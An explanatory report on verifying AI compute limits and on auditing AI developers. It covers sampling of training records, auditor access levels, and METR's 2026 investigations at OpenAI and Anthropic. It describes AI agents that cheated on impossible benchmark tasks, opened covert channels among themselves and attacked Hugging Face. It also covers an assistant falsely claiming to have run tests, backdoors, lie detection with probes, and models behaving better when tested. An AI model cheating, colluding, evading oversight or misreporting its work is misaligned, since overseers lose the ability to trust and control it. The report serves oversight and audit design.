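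10^25 / (0.059 × 10,000 × 2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 87 days

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a thermal camera adds little to what a power meter shows. Heat is more useful for finding undeclared data centres.

### Re-running samples of the work

With the developer's cooperation, a verifier can check much more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that developers keep training transcripts, which include snapshots of a model's weights saved during training. A verifier with two consecutive snapshots, and the data and code used between them, can repeat that segment of training from the first snapshot and check whether it leads to the second.

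The developer also has to be unable to change the record afterwards. Cryptographic commitments solve this. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but it later lets anyone confirm that the file is still the same, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain. A full check could work like this:

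1. The developer divides the work of all its declared chips into segments and keeps the snapshots, data and code for each one.
2. As each segment ends, the developer sends the verifier a commitment to its records.
3. The verifier later picks some segments at random.
4. The developer loads the records for those segments into a computing cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster checks them against the commitments.
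5. The cluster re-runs the segments and reports only whether the results match.
6. The verifier adds up the chip-hours that the records explain and checks that too few remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The results will rarely match to the last digit, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier has to allow small differences without letting a developer hide anything in them.

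Random sampling makes the check affordable. Suppose 1 per cent of the segments are false, perhaps because some chips that supposedly served customers were really training a secret model. The calculation is the same as for an inspector who checks a random sample of chips, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks a verifier needs depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number of segments. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment, the verifier needs about 30 checks if a tenth of the segments are false and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is.

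Whether 1 per cent is a sensible target depends on the size of the cluster. Over a year, 10,000 B200s provide 87.6 million chip-hours. At top speed, 1 per cent of that is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. For 100,000 chips it is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the verifier would have to look for a much smaller share of false segments and do several times as many checks.

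If each segment covers one hour of the whole cluster's work, a year has 8,760 segments, and re-running 300 of them takes about 3.4 per cent of the original computing. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed for each check but require more snapshots. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, one snapshot of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so hourly snapshots for a year would fill about seven petabytes.

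The 95 per cent figure depends on several assumptions. The developer must not be able to predict which segments the verifier will choose, so the verifier has to choose them after the commitments are made. Every false segment must also fail when the cluster re-runs it. If only half would fail, the verifier needs about 600 checks. There must also be enough false segments to find, since 300 checks would miss a single false segment among 8,760 about 97 per cent of the time.

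Above all, the record has to cover every machine. A developer with a second, undeclared data centre can pass all 300 checks with accurate records from the first. Sampling can't detect this, so overseers have to find undeclared machines by other means, such as chip registers, satellite images and informants.

### The network and the trusted cluster

A developer could also give the verifier false inputs, for example by claiming that a job processed customers' questions when it really processed training data. Monitoring the network makes this harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device for the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Taps in the device capture what goes in and out, so the verifier can later compare this record with the operator's account. So far this is only a schematic design.

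Limiting the network between groups of chips can hinder large training runs even if nobody examines the traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising and suggest, for instance, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. Answering questions in text needs little bandwidth, but groups that train a model together have to exchange adjustments to all its weights, which is about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. A link that carries one megabyte per second would need more than nine days to send the adjustments once, yet it could carry text for thousands of users.

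Inspectors would have to make sure that no other cables existed, but they would not need to see any code. Developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works now may have to come down later. A limit low enough to prevent training could also make the chips useless for video.

Re-running samples raises a different problem, which is who should own the trusted cluster. Within one country, a regulator could use a secure government facility or supervise the work on the developer's premises. Rival states are unlikely to send each other their most valuable models, so they would need to build and guard a neutral data centre together, where neither could see the other's data. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure hard to achieve, and Harack and colleagues say that even a roadmap for building it still needs research.

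### Designs for agreements between states

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and lets the chip prove which code it ran. The other uses new network hardware that produces commitments about all the traffic. This hardware might take only months to design and install, but Harack and colleagues say the cost and time of using it at scale are unknown.

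Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the methods they examined need years of research. But they are more hopeful about a near-term agreement, because physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. The two groups disagree mostly about what states will accept. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres for secret work, so verification must reveal almost nothing, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be worried enough about AI to let inspectors in.

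Experts disagree about the hardware too. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board adds that confidential computing is probably not secure against every attack a state could mount.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals by dividing verification into three tasks: preventing violations at known sites, ensuring new chips go only to known sites, and finding hidden sites. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared work.

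Just four of them set compute thresholds: the "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues; a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025); Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows how long a secret site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s would take to reach the banned level of compute, if each chip ran at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s.

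| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring or licensing above | Time for the secret site to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 29 days |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 8 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 8 years |

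Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that can be reliably found by satellite at roughly 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips could belong to a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

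Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed if its owner deliberately concealed it. Researchers can use sales records to trace 15.7 million of about 20 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. An agreement with a low threshold therefore depends on finding sites that current methods may miss. A high threshold is easier to enforce but permits more powerful models.

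The proposals include many overlapping checks for known sites but fewer for hidden ones. The table shows where one check can make up for another.

| Layer | Backup | If the layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters, network taps and re-running at known sites | One another, and inspectors | Another check may still catch the violation |
| Commitments from confidential computing | Commitments from network hardware | Verification can continue if the site has both |
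| Neutral data centre | None in the design by Harack and colleagues | Neither kind of commitment is of much use, since nobody can safely examine the secret data |
| Search for hidden sites | Several methods, but most weaken as sites get smaller | No check at a known site can make up for it |

The neutral data centre and the search for hidden sites are therefore the single points of failure. A state could reduce its dependence on the neutral data centre by building two, at considerable expense. Money helps less with finding hidden sites, because a small data centre looks like any other building in satellite images, electricity records and aerial photographs alike. The usefulness of informants depends less on a site's size, although a small site has fewer employees who could talk. At known sites, inspectors can at least have the power cut off as a crude last resort.

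### Inspectors or instruments

Inspectors could already count chips, install cameras, look for extra cables and confirm that idle machines are off. The draft treaty relies heavily on such inspections. If its monitoring body cannot be confident about what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and continued checks by inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off.

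Chips earn money only when they are running, and inspectors can't tell what a running chip computes without logs, code or instruments. Each of these can expose trade secrets or military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that they can admit inspectors later without revealing anything about that equipment.

Instruments reveal less and run all the time, and power meters can raise an alarm during a forbidden run. Re-running samples gives stronger evidence but detects fraud only afterwards. None of these methods is fully remote. Somebody has to install the probes and taps and guard them against tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that their method would need continuous on-site monitoring.

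Inspection and instruments therefore complement each other. An agreement could begin with frequent visits and many machines switched off, then allow more computing and require fewer visits as the instruments prove reliable. This would also produce the measurements from working data centres that the research on power still lacks.

A regulator dealing with companies in its own country has an easier job. It can order developers to keep commitments and snapshots, fine them if the records are false, and re-run samples without a neutral data centre. For the largest declared training runs, it could combine these checks with cloud billing records without waiting for new chips. The main engineering work left is to agree on a format for the records and on how closely a re-run has to match the original.

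## Deciding how much access an auditor needs

Checks on a data centre can show how large a training run was, but not whether the resulting model is biased, dishonest or dangerous. For that, an auditor has to examine the model, and often the company behind it. Auditors tend to ask for as much access as they can get, while developers resist because access can expose trade secrets and private data. The two sides can agree more easily if they start with the question the audit has to answer and then work out what evidence is needed to answer it.

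More access helps an auditor only if the question can be settled by measurement. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the example of COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives (people wrongly rated as likely to reoffend) and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in each group. Access to the software would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what "fair" meant.

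### What each kind of access can settle

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read the outputs | Does a hiring model accept men more often than women? | Does some secret phrase make the model ignore its rules? |
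| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | How likely is one particular dangerous answer? | Can further training restore an ability that safety training suppressed? |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the values inside the model as it works) and the ability to train it further | Does training on 100 harmful examples restore that ability? | Did the developer ignore a failed safety test? |
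| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Did the developer ignore a failed safety test? | How does the released model behave today? |

Black-box access is enough when the audit question is about the model's ordinary behaviour. An auditor who submits 1,000 comparable applications from men and 1,000 from women can measure the gap in acceptance rates to within about 4.4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, and would learn little more about the gap by looking inside the model.

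Grey-box access helps auditors assess rare outputs. If a chatbot gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies, an auditor with black-box access needs about 300,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who can also read the probability of each word can multiply these probabilities to calculate the chance of that exact answer almost at once, but must already know the wording to check.

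White-box access lets auditors use many more techniques, but it also carries the greatest risk of theft. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's decisions as well as the model. It also saves time, since auditors who know what the developer has already tested can test other things.

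Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, grey-box access means server logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, without the model's internals. A contract or law should therefore list what the auditor will receive instead of relying on a label.

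### The 2024 case against black-box audits

As far as was publicly known when Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, developers had mostly given outside auditors black-box access, which lets them query a model but not inspect its inner workings. Their central objection to this was that queries can reveal a failure but can't prove there are none. If a failure occurs on one prompt in a million, an auditor needs about three million random prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random prompts are very unlikely to expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. If that input is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible sequences.

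A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw alone.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model or its input would affect the result, to work out how to alter a prompt to bring the model closer to failure. Researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. Auditors can also search for failures by fine-tuning the model, because a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training.

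Casper and colleagues also hoped that auditors could find evidence of safety inside a model. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than any number of sample conversations. A classifier that could tell wouldn't show that the model panders, since a model can represent a user's politics without pandering. A classifier can also miss information that is there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

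*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible. An auditor with only documents might never discover that the system behaves differently from its description.

Since then, AI models have become good at designing queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients. They had GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 models three times each, using only the models' predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies, and a typical run took 16 minutes. Giving it the weights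 of two models hardly improved its descriptions of them.

This weakens the 2024 argument, at least for broad flaws in simple models. The clinical models had only 25 inputs, and the under-predicted groups each contained 6 to 13 per cent of patients, so a competent search would find them quickly. Liu and Yang wrote a script knowing the kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The study gives no reason to expect the same success with a backdoor in a language model. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but someone would still have to sort through them.

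### Varying access, queries and computing together

Researchers can measure how much more an auditor would learn from deeper access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did so in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying access to the model, the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity at the same time. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 paper on black-box access as a minimum.

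Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes information from the audited model and estimates the answer to the audit question. The experiment works like this:

1. Choose a question with a known right answer, and a way to score the probe.
2. Train a probe using one combination of access, queries and probe size.
3. Score it on cases it has not encountered before.
4. Repeat for every other combination, with 64 runs of each.
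5. Connect the combinations that score equally well. Where these lines slope, one resource can replace another.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the model's raw score or word probabilities. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

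| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each gap estimated | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
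| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Detection score rises by about 0.19 | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Little gain beyond about 100 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little gain beyond the smallest probes | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

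In the fairness task, the error is the average distance between the estimated and true gaps, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. For the other two tasks, the detection score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

For fairness audits, access to the model's internals made little difference, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. More queries and a larger probe helped most when combined, because a small probe could not make much use of 100 answers.

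In this scenario, the simulated developer manipulates its answers. When the auditor submits an input, the developer returns the model's response to a similar input that produces the opposite prediction. With access only to predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer still carries information about the real input that later layers have lost.

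These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that includes auditors with a single query per model, who did little better than guess. Detection also depends on how well the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute that the model was about equally confident in. When Goyal and colleagues dropped this precaution, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

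**Lies.** The language models were Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In each transcript, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and some of the models had instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions. With the largest probe, the average scores were:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
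| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Plus five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Almost all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from one layer. Extra computing capacity made little difference, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models under pressure from a user with harmful intentions chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral, although they had scored somewhat higher, at 0.57 and 0.56, with access to word probabilities but not hidden layers. When the probes could read hidden layers, training on more transcripts also slightly lowered their average score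 on new kinds of lies. This is probably because the extra information let them specialise in the lies they were trained on.

### Where one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues call the trade-off between resources an exchange rate. If a developer refuses to reveal hidden layers, an auditor might accept more transcripts instead. The auditor can work out how many from Goyal and colleagues' detailed results for the largest probe.

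| Model | Score with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | Transcripts needed for the same score with only text and word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.85 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.94 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen | 0.98 | More than 3,000 |

The rate is roughly ten to one for Mistral, but there may be no practical rate for Qwen, since 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave only 0.88. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

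More data can't make up for limited access when the data doesn't contain the evidence the auditor is missing. In the manipulation task, thousands of plain predictions were no more useful than one, because each false answer looked like something the model might have said. Trading data for access also fails when the probe is applied to a new kind of lie, because more of either can then make the result worse.

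Charnock and colleagues had argued in January that one aspect of access does not appear to substitute for another. A backdoor, for example, can be very hard to find without white-box access, even if the auditor has the full training data. But they allow for partial trade-offs, since word probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs and so can compensate for a short deadline. Goyal and colleagues' results fit this qualified view, in that substitution works within a range that depends on the question and the model.

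An auditor can't calculate the exchange rate in the middle of a negotiation, because the method requires every level of access and the right answers. Researchers would have to measure it in advance on open models, or developers would have to do so on their own. Even then, several features of the experiment limit how far its numbers carry over:

- The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers. They are useful for showing why a resource matters, but not for setting a number of queries for a frontier model.
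- "Compute" means the size of the probe. The experiment says little about how many chips an auditor needs to search for dangerous abilities or run long tasks with an AI agent.
- Roughly half the transcripts in the main lie-detection test were lies. In ordinary use lies are presumably much rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false.
- Access stopped at hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, training data or internal documents, which are central to the 2024 argument.
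- A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower limit on what auditors could do.

The experiment therefore narrows the 2024 argument without refuting it. Black-box access can be enough to measure average behaviour, and access to a single hidden layer may be nearly as good as full access for detecting familiar lies. But black-box access remains a poor basis for claiming that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour, or for auditing a developer that might falsify the answers.

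### Standard levels of access and assurance

Negotiating every item from scratch takes time, so some researchers have proposed standard packages of access. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for tests of dangerous abilities, based on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
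|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including written reasoning, saved versions from training, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the option to turn off safety filters | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
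| AL2 | Adds word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and the filters' responses | Adds internal test methods and settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and full access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Major advances, or releases that depend on the results |

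Each access level takes more of the developer's staff time and needs stronger security than the one below it, though Charnock and colleagues don't estimate what each would cost. They think frontier developers could provide AL2 now. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

Auditors often get less access than even AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers from the evaluation group METR investigated for six days in August 2026. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

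*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence others can place in an audit's conclusion. The higher levels cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

| Level | Time | Access and information | Estimated cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
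| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Adds grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, broader interviews | About $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
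| AAL-3, high | Several years | Adds white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Possibly several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by independent teams | Possibly several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

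Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose estimates. At AAL-1, auditors would typically conclude that, within three weeks, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-3, they could conclude that the developer had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic, because that level needs the kind of verification that an international treaty would require, which Harack and colleagues thought would take five years of serious effort.

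Standard levels make it easier to compare audits and harder for a developer to describe a week of queries as a thorough review. But neither scale specifies how many queries or how much computing each level includes, and a level can include access that a particular audit doesn't need. A fairness auditor with AL3 access to gradients might still have too few queries.

### A worked specification

Suppose a regulator receives complaints that an AI coding assistant tells users it has run their software's tests when it hasn't. An auditor can check this with black-box access by running the assistant on the auditor's own computers, recording every command, and comparing the record with what the assistant claims. Although the complaint is about honesty, the auditor doesn't need the model's activations to establish whether a claim is false.

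Activations are useful only if the auditor also wants to know whether the model internally represented the claim as false, which might help distinguish deception from confusion. The specification below leaves that question for a second stage.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant falsely claim to have run tests in more than one task in 1,000? |
| Passing result | No more than one false claim in 4,750 tasks |
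| Access, first stage | Black-box access to the released version with its usual instructions and tools, at a rate of at least 500 tasks a day |
| Access, second stage | Only if the assistant fails: word probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output, for up to 3,000 transcripts that the auditor chooses |
| Queries | 5,000 tasks, including 250 for a trial run |
| Computing budget | 250 million tokens and 500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the first stage, with a separate budget for the second |
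| Duration | 40 business days: ten to prepare, ten to run the tasks, ten to review records, ten in reserve for the second stage |
| Documents | System prompt, tool permissions, version history, internal tests of false claims, user complaints, a description of how training rewarded completed tasks |
| Records of real use | 3,000 sessions that the auditor picks at random, with the commands the assistant ran |
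| Expiry | When the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools |

The table's rule allows no more than one false claim in 4,750 tasks because an assistant with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing. Requiring no false claims in 3,000 tasks would give the same protection with fewer tasks. However, it would fail a much better assistant, with a true rate of one in 10,000, about 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent under the table's rule.

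The computing budget assumes 50,000 tokens per task and a model with 70 billion active parameters. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the total is:

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 5,000 × 50,000 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 24 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The allowance is 500 hours because models use chips much less efficiently when they write text one token at a time, and some tasks will need repeating. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the contract should guarantee the tokens and the daily rate, since the auditor can't control the chips.

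The auditor needs the records of real use, a form of outside-the-box evidence, because the assistant may behave better when it recognises a test. The auditor has to choose the sessions, because a developer could leave out the embarrassing ones. The documents help to explain a bad result. For instance, they might show that training rewarded the assistant for reporting success without checking whether the tests had run, which would be an obvious possible cause.

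The second stage would give weaker evidence. To train a probe, the auditor needs many examples of false claims, and if the assistant makes only a few, the auditor would have to instruct it to make more. Goyal and colleagues also trained their probes on instructed lies, and the probes did badly on most other kinds of lies. The auditor should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of deception.

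The 40-business-day audit is closest in length to AAL-1, which suggests it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Running the tasks would use 250 million tokens, which cost $2,500 at an assumed price of $10 per million, so most of the money would pay people to design the tasks, check the claims and read the records.

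## Agreeing the terms of an audit: secrecy, independence and publication

Suppose the coding assistant in the specification above makes 40 false claims in 4,750 tasks, and the developer's training documents explain why. The auditor wants to publish the number and the explanation. The developer accepts publication of the number but regards its training methods as trade secrets. The outcome will probably depend on the contract they signed before the tests began. That contract has to settle the scope of the audit, who chooses and pays the auditor, which staff the auditor may question, what the developer may remove from the report, and what happens when they disagree.

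METR took part in two investigations in 2026 whose terms are public in unusual detail, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into programs through a specified flaw. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

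On 29 July OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair given the impossible tasks. But the agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. There was good reason to ask about a pattern, because OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using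 unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

The investigation was originally meant to take two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Allowing for overlap, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the researchers would have based their conclusions on about a fifth of them.

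To check whether the larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could repeat this test with little effort whenever they have a second record to sample from.

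The investigators could not query the model behind most of the hacking, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. It made errors, and its summaries tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but can't rule that out. A contract could avoid this problem by letting auditors bring another company's model, perhaps an open-weight one that runs on the developer's machines so that the transcripts stay there.

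OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. According to the researchers, it made no other redactions important to their conclusions except those marked in the report.

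The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. They took no payment, but an auditor who depends on a company for future access can evidently feel pressure without a fee.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is the company's own account of the incident. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their work doesn't confirm it.

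### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed to the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's account of what Anthropic shared. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic specialists met METR's team frequently. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

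METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic received a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

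Readers can therefore check only part of the argument. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap, but outsiders can't weigh them against the internal evidence. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it is not confident about this. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

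Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

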